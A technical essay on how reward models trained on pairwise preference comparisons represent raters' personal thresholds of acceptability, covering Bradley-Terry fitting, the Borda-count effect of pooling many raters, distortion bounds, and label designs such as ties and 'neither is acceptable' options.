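Under the penalised objective, a larger drop in reward makes the trained model less likely to write the story past the threshold. Suppose the starting language model writes the two stories equally often and β = 1. After five comparisons, the trained model would write the story past the threshold about 8% of the time with δ = 1/2 and 0.2% of the time with δ = 1/98.

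### How steeply a network's scores can fall

A table with a separate score for every story could represent a sudden drop exactly. A neural network computes a continuous function of its numerical inputs, so its scores pass through the values in between. If the score can change by at most 20 per unit of severity, a drop of 6 needs at least 0.3 units. The steepest possible drop would run from 0.35 to 0.65 if it were centred on our rater's threshold.

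Inside that band, the model makes two kinds of error. Given equally good stories at 0.48 and 0.52, the rater picks the milder one 99.8% of the time, but the model predicts 69%. Given equally good stories at 0.36 and 0.48, both acceptable, the rater has no preference, but the model predicts that the milder one wins 92% of the time, so it penalises stories the rater would have been happy to read.

The limit of 20 is only an illustration. Larger weights allow steeper slopes, but the regularisation that keeps gaps finite also tends to keep slopes gentle. A reward model also reads text rather than receiving severity as an input, and two stories that differ by one sentence of torture may have very similar internal representations. If so, the score has to change quickly over the short distance between them.

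Training lowers the logistic loss, but developers usually care about ranking error, the share of pairs that the model puts in the wrong order. In their main result, Mohri and Zhong proved that a loss close to the best achievable does not guarantee a low ranking error when the scoring functions come from a class in which some pairs of responses always get nearly equal scores. They argue that neural networks are such a class.

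Two equally good stories on either side of the threshold, at 0.499 and 0.501, show why. With a slope of at most 20, their scores can differ by at most 0.04. If the rater always picks the milder story, a model that scores it 0.04 higher has a loss of 0.673, the lowest possible, and a model that scores it 0.04 lower has a loss of 0.713. The ranking error goes from 0% to 100% while the loss rises by only 0.04. The proof puts all the data on one such pair and lets the largest possible score gap shrink to zero.

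This is a worst case, and ordinary datasets contain many pairs that are easier to separate. For stories at 0.2 and 0.8, the loss is about 0.002 if the model puts them 6 points apart in the right order and about 6 if it reverses them. A low average loss is therefore decent evidence that the model orders such pairs correctly, but weak evidence about pairs close to τ.

Mohri and Zhong can restore the guarantee by requiring every two responses to differ in score by at least some margin γ. A continuous network generally cannot meet this requirement. If its preference between two responses reverses as the prompt gradually changes, the difference between their scores must pass through zero. Decision trees and networks with rounded outputs can meet it because their scores can jump. The same reasoning applies when the prompt stays fixed and one response gradually becomes more severe. As that response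 crosses the threshold, a continuous model must predict an uncertain choice over some range of severity, even if the rater is never uncertain.

Their practical remedy is a loss that encourages, but doesn't require, a larger margin when the two texts differ more. This raised ranking accuracy from 59% with ordinary DPO to 70% on the most ambiguous fifth of test pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instruction-following comparisons. For a personal threshold, though, it could make things worse. Two stories that are identical except for one sentence of torture are close as texts, so the loss encourages only a small margin where the rater's evaluation drops. Developers can choose another measure of difference, but they would need to know where the threshold is to choose one that reflects it.

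Theoretical guarantees for deep reward models often rely on assumptions that rule out sharp thresholds. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) bounds the error of a network trained on comparisons, given a fixed list of possible responses. It assumes that the true reward has a finite range, which excludes a strict veto, and that each response's reward varies smoothly with the prompt. The second assumption fails if changing the prompt can push a response across the threshold, as when a person accepts a description of a wound in a horror story but not in a bedtime story. A steep but continuous drop satisfies the assumption but makes the bound looser. Networks may still learn sudden drops well in practice, but this guarantee does not cover them.

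### How many comparisons cross the threshold

Only a straddling pair shows the penalty directly. If a developer draws the two severities independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, they straddle the threshold with probability 2τ(1 − τ), which is 50% at τ = 0.5, 18% at τ = 0.9 and 9.5% at τ = 0.95. A rater who makes ten comparisons, about the average in one of the datasets described earlier, has a 14% chance of seeing no straddling pair if τ = 0.9 and a 37% chance if τ = 0.95.

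Real severities are rarely uniformly distributed. A language model that has already had safety training may write few severe responses, and if only 1% of its responses lie past the rater's threshold, about 2% of random pairs have one response on each side of it. Many of those pairs also give little information about where the threshold is. When the rater rejects a story with severity 0.95 in favour of an equally good one with severity 0.1, the threshold could be almost anywhere between them.

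Pukdee and colleagues measure this kind of gap in the data with a quantity they call connectivity. It is low when two reward functions can agree on nearly all the compared pairs but still differ a lot on the responses that matter. If no pairs straddle the threshold, a reward with no penalty and a reward with λ = 6 predict the same choices, and connectivity is zero. Their bound on a reward model's error is inversely proportional to connectivity.

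They also measured connectivity in real data by training simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and testing them all on UltraFeedback. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which focus on safety, produced larger average score gaps than SHP, which contains preferences from Reddit, but had 5 and 18 times lower connectivity to the test data. Models trained on the two safety datasets reached 74.0% and 74.8% accuracy, against 78.4% for SHP. The datasets also differ in subject, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of connectivity, but the result fits the theory that clear preferences do not help much if the comparisons cover the wrong differences.

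### No score means "unacceptable"

The rater chooses y2 over y1 73% of the time and y4 over y3 73% of the time, so the formula gives both pairs the same score gap of 1. However, the rater would gladly read either story in one pair and neither story in the other. Comparisons don't capture this difference because they leave the scores without a natural zero.

If a prompt asks for a torture scene, all the candidate responses may lie past the threshold. Scores of 3 and 4 fit a comparison between two of them just as well as scores of −3 and −2. These comparisons therefore don't require the model to give the responses low scores, though it may still do so by generalising from other prompts' pairs in which only one response is past the threshold.

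The problem matters in practice when a developer uses best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. If all N are unacceptable, the method returns the least bad one. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) found that the number of returned responses below a minimum standard more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32. They also point out that raters for HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset of human comparisons, could mark that neither response was valid, but its developers removed those cases before training. This discarded direct evidence of what raters found unacceptable.

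Fixing a zero by convention does not solve this. Glickman's other method adds an imaginary competitor with a score of zero and gives every real competitor a fractional win and a fractional loss against it. The scores then have a definite zero, but it marks the strength of an invented opponent that no rater compared with the responses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep learning theory, therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy and calibration on new comparisons and by its effects when used, rather than by its raw scores. A meaningful zero requires another kind of label, such as "I would refuse both".

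### Near-certain choices and untested pairs

Strong rejections can also disturb the ranking of responses the rater finds acceptable. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the odds of preferring i to j equal the odds of preferring i to k multiplied by the odds of preferring k to j. Suppose i and j are acceptable stories, k lies past the threshold, and the rater has compared each of them only with k. The model's prediction for i against j then depends on the difference between two large reward gaps, the one between i and k and the one between j and k.

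*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows that such predictions can change a lot when a strong preference changes slightly. In its example, the data give i a 99% chance of beating k, and k a 2% chance of beating j, so the formula gives i a 67% chance of beating j. If training puts the first probability at 99.99% instead, the prediction rises to 99.5%, and at 98.01% it falls to 50%. The paper proves that this sensitivity has no upper limit as probabilities approach 0 or 1, and that it affects every smooth model of this general form, with or without the logistic function.

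Regularisation can turn this sensitivity into a systematic bias. Suppose i has beaten k in all 50 of their comparisons, and j has beaten k in all five of theirs. The rater has given no reason to think that i is better than j. But with δ = 1/98, Glickman's imaginary wins make the model predict that i beats j about 76% of the time, because the developer tested i against k more often.

To test whether the effect also occurs in a trained language model, Xu and Kankanhalli used DPO to give Llama-3-8B-Instruct artificial preferences among dogs, cats and birds. They fixed the preference for the first animal over the second at 99%, varied the preference for the second over the third, and left out comparisons of the first with the third. The model's preference for the first over the third swung from near 0 to near 1 after fairly small changes in the data. Some swings occurred outside the range that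 the theory predicts, so the test supports the general concern more than the exact formula. Xu and Kankanhalli tentatively attribute these swings to existing biases in the model and difficulties in optimisation.

They describe a tradeoff between representing near-certain preferences faithfully and keeping other predictions stable. For a person with a threshold, weakening the near-certain preferences means shrinking the drop in reward at the threshold. Ranking three or more responses at a time makes the other predictions more stable, but costs more per label.

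### What more data can fix

More comparisons can locate the threshold if they include enough stories near it. With 20 equally good stories spread evenly over the severity scale, the last acceptable story and the first unacceptable one are about 0.05 apart, and with 200 they are about 0.005 apart. A steeper fall in the reward also fits the extra data better, but the network must be able to represent it. Direct comparisons between acceptable stories fix the unstable predictions, because the model no longer has to infer the preference from two near-certain rejections.

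The order of two responses is much easier to learn than the gap between their rewards. Luo and colleagues prove that clear preferences for the best response improve the guarantee that a reward model will choose it. But a near-certain choice contains little information about the gap's size. In Xing (2026), *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, the information in one comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the choice. For an attentive rater without a default tendency, estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 16 comparisons if the gap is near zero and about 1,600 if it is 6. For the same reason, Luo and colleagues' error bound weakens as the range of rewards grows.

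Sun and colleagues advise comparing responses with similar rewards, where choices are less predictable. For a soft cutoff, that means comparing an excellent story past the threshold with a poor one below it, so that the difference in quality nearly cancels the penalty. With λ = 6, the better story would need an advantage of about six points, but the largest difference in our example is three. With a veto, no advantage in quality is large enough, and adding more comparisons across the threshold only makes the fitted gap larger.

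More ordinary comparisons from the same rater cannot supply the missing zero or resolve an ambiguity about attention. Xing models the log odds of a choice as a default tendency plus the true difference in reward multiplied by the rater's attention, and proves that choices alone cannot separate the three. Suppose a rater picks the milder of two equally good stories 90% of the time. The rater may have a soft cutoff with a penalty of 2.2. Or the rater may have a veto, notice the offending sentence 80% of the time, and choose at random otherwise. Both explanations predict the same 90%, so more comparisons of the same pair would not distinguish them.

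## What is lost when many people's comparisons are pooled

With enough comparisons near the threshold, a reward model trained on one person's choices can put the drop in roughly the right place. But most reward models learn from many people, whose utilities drop at different severities, and must represent them all with one score. Bradley-Terry training does not make this score the average of their utilities, and even an average would hide the individual thresholds.

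### Averaging utilities turns steps into a slope

Suppose that everyone agrees about quality and has a soft cutoff with the same penalty λ, but that thresholds differ. Let F(s) be the share of people whose threshold lies below s. At severity s, those people subtract λ and everyone else subtracts nothing, so the mean utility is

ū(y) = q(y) − λ·F(s(y)).

If the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then F(s) = s and the mean becomes q − λs, which falls linearly with s. With λ = 6, 40% of readers take six points off a story at severity 0.4, and the other 60% take off none. The average loss is 2.4 points, although no reader takes off that amount.

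The slope of the averaged reward at any severity equals λ times the density of thresholds there. A steep stretch therefore shows that many people's thresholds lie close together, but it is little evidence of how abruptly any one of them reacts. If half the readers have a threshold at 0.3 and half at 0.7, the average drops by three points at each threshold, which is half the drop for any individual reader.

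The loss matters as soon as a developer optimises the average. If quality rises with severity as q = 4s, λ = 6 and thresholds are evenly spread, the mean utility is 4s − 6s = −2s. This is highest at s = 0, so everyone gets the mildest and dullest story, worth 0 points. Each reader would rather have a story at their own threshold, which would be worth 2 points on average. If quality rises twice as fast, the mean becomes 2s and everyone gets the most graphic story. That story is past nearly everyone's threshold, and three quarters of readers would prefer one at their own.

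Psychologists know this effect from learning curves. Average performance on a task tends to improve smoothly with practice, but Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, found that a curve made of separate pieces fitted 25,280 individual records better than a single smooth one. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* describes the extreme case, in which each learner discovers a rule suddenly but at a different time, so the group average rises gradually. It cites Estes's early warning that infinitely many sets of individual curves can produce the same mean curve.

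### Bradley-Terry training ranks by Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model. In pooled data, the rater's identity and threshold are both hidden context. They prove that Bradley-Terry training on such data orders responses by Borda count, the average share of other responses that each one beats. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a separate, freely adjustable score for each response.

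Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Raising a response's score changes the loss in proportion to the difference between its predicted and observed average win rates, so at the minimum the two must be equal for every response. Against a fixed set of opponents, a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the response with the higher observed win rate, which is its Borda count, must also have the higher score. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO implies a reward that ranks responses in the same order.

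In the running example, everyone prefers y2 to y1, but only the 10% of people with a veto prefer y2 to y3 or y4, so the Borda count of y2 is (1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 0.40. The other 90% prefer y4 to every alternative. The 10% with a veto have no preference between y4 and y3, which counts as half a win for each, so the Borda count of y4 is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.95)/3 = 0.92.

| Response | Severity | Borda count | Fitted Bradley-Terry reward | Mean utility |
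|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0 | 1 |
| y2 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.9 | 2 |
| y3 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 2.9 | −7.3 |
| y4 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 4.5 | −6.4 |

The fitted reward, with y1 set to zero, keeps rising past the minority's veto threshold at 0.5. Mean utility falls sharply there and is highest for y2. If the starting language model writes the four stories equally often and β = 1, the trained model writes y3 or y4 about 93% of the time.

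The ranking depends on how large the minority is, but not on how strongly it objects. If the minority's share is m, the average win rates of y2 and y4 are (1 + 2m)/3 and (3 − 2.5m)/3, so y2 ranks above y4 only when m exceeds 4/9. The utility of −100 does not affect these rates. With a minority of one third, y3 would score below y2, so the reward would dip just past the threshold, but y4 would still score highest.

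Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as a rule that favours broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones. In this example the advantage is small, since y2 needs the support of 44% of raters instead of the 50% it would need in a direct vote against y4. Many developers remove this advantage by replacing each pair's labels with the majority's choice before training. Bradley-Terry training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, so the minority's labels on each pair have no effect.

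The figure of 4/9 also depends on which stories are compared. Adding 16 near-copies of y1 to the four stories would put y2 above y4, even with the minority still at 10% and no rater changing their mind. This happens because everyone prefers y2 to each copy, while only nine people in ten prefer y4 to it. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that standard reward learning is sensitive to near-duplicates in this way and proposes giving less weight to responses that resemble many others. Language models often produce such paraphrases, so how much a minority's threshold counts may depend partly on what the model happened to write.

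### Why strong objections count for little

Siththaranjan and colleagues restate the Borda count in a way that shows where the strength of an objection is lost. They replace each person's utility for a response with the share of rival responses it beats for that person, counting a tie as half, then average over people. The minority's −100 for y4 becomes 0.17, because y4 beats none of its three rivals and ties with one. A utility of −10 would also become 0.17. The majority's 4 becomes 1. However much someone hates a response, they can lower its Borda count by no more than their share of the population.

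This loss is sometimes harmless. The Borda order matches the order of mean utilities if people's deviations from the mean are independent and identically distributed across responses and meet a mild further condition. Thresholds violate both independence and identical distribution. In the running example, people agree exactly about y1 and y2 but differ by more than 100 points about y3 and y4, so the deviations are not identically distributed. They are not independent either, because whoever rejects y3 also rejects y4.

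Pooled training can still rank responses wrongly when the majority prefers the response with the higher mean utility in every pair. In a counterexample from the same paper, response a has utility 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest, b has utility 3 for 90% and 1 for the rest, and c has utility 2 for everyone. The mean utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2, and the majority preference in each pair matches that order. But pooled training puts b first, because b wins 65% of its comparisons on average and a wins 60%. The average for b is higher because 90% of people prefer it to c.

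Pooling can also exaggerate an objection. Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a small synthetic experiment in which responses vary along one scale from 0 to 1. Up to 0.8, everyone's utility equals the response's position on the scale. Beyond 0.8, half the people get a utility of twice the position and the other half get none. Mean utility keeps rising to the end of the scale, but the Borda count drops from 0.90 to 0.45 at 0.8, and the learned reward followed the Borda count. Here the reward model does show a sharp drop, because half the population objects, but it doesn't reflect how much the other half gains.

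These examples assume that people always choose the response they prefer. If people choose with Bradley-Terry noise, pooled training has a further bias. For utilities that are linear in a response's features, *The Sign Estimator* (2025) derives this bias and an alternative estimator. Each person's influence is proportional to the average of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the person chooses the first response in a pair. When someone is undecided, p(1 − p) is 0.25. When a soft cutoff with λ = 6 decides between two equally good stories, it is about 0.0025, a hundred times smaller. By this measure, people with strong thresholds have little influence on the pairs they care about most.

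### Comparisons alone cannot recover mean utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm, whatever its training formula, can always recover the order of mean utilities from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. Suppose a mild story is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, a graphic story is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so its mean is 1. In a second population, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, so its mean is −1. In both populations, half the people prefer the graphic story, so the pooled comparisons are identical. Any algorithm will therefore rank the stories the same way for both populations, and that ranking will be wrong for one of them.

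Noise in people's choices helps only if the data record who made each choice. Many repeated comparisons from one person would reveal how strongly that person feels, at least for moderate differences. The logistic curve flattens at large gaps in utility, so once choices are pooled, doubling an already strong dislike barely changes the average win rate, and populations with quite different mean utilities can produce identical win rates. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* shows that with only two groups of people, each choosing by its own Bradley-Terry model, the rewards from any RLHF algorithm can be arbitrarily far from the population's mean rewards.

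Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility this can cost. They scale everyone's utilities to between 0 and 1 and multiply utility differences by a number η before applying the logistic function, so a larger η means more decisive choices. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of what the method chooses, for the worst possible population. If each person contributes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

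(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is about 3 at η = 6. In the worst case, then, people get a third of the average utility that they could have had.

Standard RLHF does worse than this floor. Its distortion is at least about η when η is large, and can grow exponentially in η when training must keep the language model close to its starting point. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains on win rates directly instead of reducing them to scores, stays at about η/2 in both settings. These are worst-case results, and distortion on an ordinary dataset may be much lower. But the guarantees weaken as choices become more decisive, and a person with a threshold chooses very decisively between options on opposite sides of it.

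When people split evenly between two options, it may be because nobody cares which is chosen or because half of them have a veto. With only one anonymous choice per person, the data look the same in both cases. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain structural conditions, two comparisons from each person can identify the mix of types in the population. The second comparison helps because we know the same person made both choices, and pooling discards that information.

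### Should strong objections count for more?

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which a minority's strong need should outweigh a majority's slight preference. A chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from well-off families who would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Training on everyone's pooled comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out. Low-income students may then miss the information that would have let them afford college, while the other users are spared only a minor inconvenience.

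The same paper warns that serving the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". In the running example, the size of the minority that can block the graphic stories depends heavily on the arbitrary value of −100 and on how the developer combines people's preferences.

| Rule | Minority needed for y2 to come first |
|---|---|
| Mean utility, veto worth −1,000 | 0.2% |
| Mean utility, veto worth −100 | 1.9% |
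| Mean utility, veto worth −10 | 14.3% |
| Mean utility after scaling each person's utilities from 0 to 1 | 40% |
| Borda count | 44.4% |
| Majority-vote labels | 50% |

If a developer asked people for these numbers and averaged the answers, one rater in 500 could decide what everyone reads by writing −1,000. That rater might not be lying. The interviews about protected values suggested that people sometimes sincerely call an objection absolute even though a large enough benefit would outweigh it.

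Scaling everyone's utilities to the same range removes this power, and with it most of the difference between a veto and a mild dislike. With a 10% minority, y4 wins again, by 0.90 to 0.40. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) presents this as a dilemma for anyone who combines preferences. In its example, 90% of one group and 30% of another prefer option a to option b. Option a has the higher average utility if everybody feels equally strongly, but b has the higher average if the second group feels three times as strongly. The choices are identical in both cases, so whoever combines the preferences has to pick the scale, and cannot then claim to have learned from the data which option maximises welfare.

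*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) still argues for collecting intensities. Nearly everyone would choose a response without a spelling mistake over the same response with one, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice, so a Bradley-Terry model gives both improvements the same importance. Whitfill and Slocum suggest asking raters how much they would pay for the better response, then dividing each rater's values by that rater's standard deviation to make raters comparable. This scaling is reasonable for weighing improvements across prompts on behalf of a single developer, but applying it to the four horror stories would shrink the veto until y4 won.

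People can also gain by lying under Borda count. The minority finds y3 and y4 equally unacceptable, so they lose nothing by pretending to prefer y3, and doing so lowers the share they need from 44.4% to 40%. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) formalises the goal of a training method under which no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. When preferences have thresholds, though, people have much more to gain by lying about intensity, which can decide the result outright, than by lying about order, which can shift the result a little when a vote is already close. That is a good reason to hesitate before averaging self-reported utilities, but it doesn't make the Borda result fair to people whose objections are real.

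### Disagreement in real preference data

How often this matters depends on how much real raters disagree, and about what. For *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual labels behind two datasets that had been released with only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Leaving out pairs on which all raters saw at most a slight difference, the researchers found that raters took opposite sides on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The original release of HelpSteer2 had excluded the pairs with high disagreement.

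Three of the researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and assigned causes, often more than one per pair. The most common was length or level of detail, in 38% of disputed MultiPref pairs and 44% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Formatting was a cause in 20% and 32%, respectively, and ambiguous prompts in 20% and 22%. Errors in the responses, which some raters may have missed or judged less serious, were a cause in 14% and 24%. MultiPref also contained many disputes about refusals, including 20% in which both responses refused in different ways.

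This is good evidence that most of the disagreement does not come from carelessness, but weaker evidence for personal thresholds. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters, and they did not test whether each rater applied a consistent cutoff. A dispute about length could come from a sharp limit on what someone will read or from a gradual preference for brevity.

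More worryingly, a reward model can score two responses far apart even when raters strongly disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models on these datasets and measured the gap between the scores for the two responses in each pair. For one model, which learned to predict combined helpfulness ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, the average gap was 1.57 points when no rater opposed the majority's choice. It was still 1.34 when some raters significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other, compared with 0.86 when most raters had called the pair a tie.

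They also tested whether a small gap between scores could flag disputed pairs. They measured how often a randomly chosen disputed pair looked more disputed than a randomly chosen pair with high agreement, so guessing gives 0.5. Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and two much larger public reward models scored 0.49 and 0.40. Training on every rater's label instead of the majority's did not help. Models that predict a distribution of rewards did better, reaching up to 0.65. Most models of both kinds predicted individual choices with 64% to 68% accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed the difference.

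Language models used as judges have a similar problem. With one widely used judging prompt, the judge declared a winner in 76% of the strongly disputed MultiPref pairs and 73% of the pairs with high agreement. When raters disagreed over whether a model should have complied or refused, the judge favoured the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. In such an evaluation, a model would lose points for refusing because some of its users would want a refusal.

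Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a more controlled test of pooling on HH-RLHF, where some labels record which response is more helpful and others which is less harmful. They used a language model to relabel half the data so that the prompt no longer revealed which criterion applied. They then tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher than the safe one 3.7% of the time. A model trained only on helpfulness labels did so 52.4% of the time, and one trained on both kinds of label did so 25.1% of the time. The two groups of labels follow different instructions, not different personal thresholds, but the mechanism is the same, because pooling turned a rule that half the labels followed almost without exception into one consideration among several.

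### Richer representations expose more conflict

A better language model can help locate a threshold because it can distinguish finer differences between responses, but some conflicts between people remain no matter what the model can distinguish. Suppose three equally large groups of readers judge three stories, and those who have a threshold apply a soft cutoff with λ = 6.

| Story | Severity | Quality | Utility, threshold 0.3 | Utility, threshold 0.6 | Utility, no threshold | Mean utility |
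|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | −4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0.8 | 3 | −3 | −3 | 3 | −1 |

Two thirds of readers prefer story B to story A, two thirds prefer C to B, and two thirds prefer A to C. Each reader is consistent, but the majority preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a two-thirds majority corresponds to a score gap of log 2, or about 0.69. The three gaps around the loop would have to add up to zero, which is impossible, so the best fit gives all three stories the same score, even though their mean utilities differ.

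Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use a cycle with the same proportions to explain their main result. A reward model converts each response into a list of numbers, its representation, and computes a score from it. They prove that the model's excess loss, compared with a perfect prediction of the pooled choices, is the exact sum of two parts. The embedding loss comes from responses that have the same representation. The agreement cost comes from conflicting preferences among responses with different representations, which no single score can satisfy.

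If the representation cannot distinguish story A from story C, the cycle disappears. A beats B a third of the time and C beats B two thirds of the time, so the merged story appears to tie with B. All the excess loss is then embedding loss, whereas with a representation that separates the three stories, all of it is agreement cost. In this example the total is about 0.057 per comparison in both cases.

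Treating similar responses alike loses little when their utilities are also similar. Dong and colleagues' bounds become less favourable to this approach as utilities become less smooth, and utilities with sharp thresholds are among the least smooth. If a representation merges two stories on either side of someone's threshold, the threshold becomes impossible to learn, which hides the disagreement.

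Dong and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data and on three real datasets of joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgments of chatbot conversations. As the representation grew, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate size, which they present as evidence that richer representations can make a reward model worse. However, if a richer representation keeps every distinction that a coarser one makes, a reward model can use it to reproduce the coarser model's scores exactly, so with perfect fitting the sum should never rise. The intermediate optimum probably reflects how the rewards were fitted.

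The Borda theorem also assumes that a model can score each response independently, but real reward models compute all their scores from shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward computed as a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one response above another even when every rater prefers the other. Training minimizes the total error over all comparisons, so the model can get a unanimous preference wrong if that preference depends on features that matter little in other comparisons. A pooled reward model may therefore fail to learn even a threshold that everyone shares, particularly if few training pairs have one response on each side of it.

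## Collecting labels that show where a person's threshold lies

Pooled comparisons don't record who made each choice or whether that person would have accepted either response. Storing a rater identifier with every label solves the first problem, but solving the second depends on what the developer asks raters.

In the running example, the reader with a veto at 0.5 finds y3 and y4 equally unacceptable. If the form forces a choice, the reader picks one at random, and the label looks like any other preference. If the form offers a tie, the reader ticks it, but they might also tick it for two equally good mild stories. Only an option such as "neither is acceptable" records that the reader rejects both.

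| Kind of label | What it shows about a threshold | Cost to the rater | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Which response wins in a straddling pair | Two texts, one click | Random picks look like preferences |
| Choice with ties | That responses past a veto are equally bad | Two texts, one click | "Both fine" and "both unacceptable" look alike |
| Graded strength of preference | That the drop is large | A harder judgment | People use the grades differently |
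| Absolute rating | A sudden fall between similar severities | One text, one number | People use the scale differently |
| "Neither is acceptable" | That the threshold lies below both responses | One more option to consider | The rater may be objecting to quality |
| Ranking of three or more | Where extra quality stops helping | Reading every text | No line between acceptable and unacceptable |
| Stated limit | The threshold itself, in words | No upsetting text | "Never" may be negotiable, and words need translating into severity |

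### Ties and indecision

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) assumes that raters without a tie option settle ties at random. Under that assumption, a Bradley-Terry model trained on their answers gives wrong estimates of preference strength. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) changes the DPO loss so that a win pushes two scores apart and a tie pulls them together. Pulling y3 and y4 together is correct for the reader with a veto, but a tie doesn't show whether both scores should be high or low.

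People may also struggle to choose because they care about two things that conflict. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) examined 20 interviews in which people decided who should receive a kidney, and found signs of indecision in 18. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

Flanigan and Si then simulated people who weigh five priorities. When undecided people had to answer anyway, they flipped a coin, followed their top priority or favoured the candidate most like themselves. Decisions based on the learned priorities lost at most 2.6% of the available utility on average, but between 17% and 39% in the worst case.

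Letting people report indecision made learning much faster. In one simulation with a moderate amount of indecision, the error in the learned priorities (maximum possible 2) fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions. After 100 questions it was 0.014, compared with 0.16 when people had to choose and 0.34 when the learner discarded undecided answers. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, but real raters may say they are undecided to avoid effort.

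### Refusing both responses

Rho and Lee treat "neither" as a third option with a score of zero. If R(y) is the score of response y, then

R(y) = log [ P(rater chooses y) / P(rater chooses neither) ].

A positive score means that the rater would rather accept the response than reject everything on offer. Ordinary comparisons don't provide this zero point. It depends on the share of "neither" answers, so a developer who discards half of them to balance the dataset raises every score by log 2, or 0.69, and moves some unacceptable responses above zero.

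The zero point of the score reflects the acceptable standard of whoever supplied the labels. Suppose a developer pools people's answers to a choice between y3 and y4, and nine in ten choose y4 while one in ten refuses both. The score of y4 is then log 9, or 2.2, so the model marks it as acceptable, including for the people who refused it. Rho and Lee let the acceptable standard vary between prompts but not between people, and they tested the method only on simulated labels.

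If a rater refuses responses only because of their severity, choosing "neither" means that their threshold is below the severity of the milder response. Choosing one response shows that the rater accepts it, but not whether they would also have accepted the other. A separate accept-or-refuse box for each response would record both judgments.

Developers often let raters reject both options but then lose that information. In *Video2World* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that build interactive worlds from videos, raters chose "both poor" in 28% of 243 judgments. When calculating rater agreement, the paper grouped these answers with judgments that the two options were equivalent and counted them all as ties.

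In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons, each rated by three to five people. They deleted a comparison if even one rater marked "Neither response is valid". If one person in ten would reject a pair this way, a comparison shown to five raters has a 41% chance of being deleted. They also kept only the three labels that agreed most, dropped pairs with large disagreements and filtered out potentially unsafe content. These steps make sense for a general dataset, but they remove most of the evidence about minority thresholds.

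### Ratings and rankings

Absolute ratings can show a threshold as a sudden fall, for example from 4 to 1 between two similar stories. But ratings are less consistent than comparisons. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 experts to judge Chinese paintings both ways. The experts' rankings scored 0.795 for agreement (1 is perfect) when they came from comparisons and 0.697 when they came from ratings. The comparisons took far more work, because each expert made 3,060 of them and only 250 ratings.

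Zhao and colleagues used comparisons to order the paintings and ratings to fix the scale. Two ways of turning comparisons into scores gave nearly identical results when anchored to a few ratings, but diverged without them. But the anchors were paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. To learn personal thresholds, a developer would need anchor ratings from each rater, including ratings of responses people disagree about.

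Ratings and comparisons can complement each other in training. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a reward model trained on ratings scored 93.0 on a standard benchmark, one trained on comparisons scored 92.7, and one trained on both scored 93.7. The two kinds of label can also conflict. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), ratings of responses seen singly and ratings of the same responses seen side by side implied inconsistent preferences in 58% of 500 comparisons. If a person's rating of a response changes with the response shown beside it, that rating is weak evidence of a fixed threshold.

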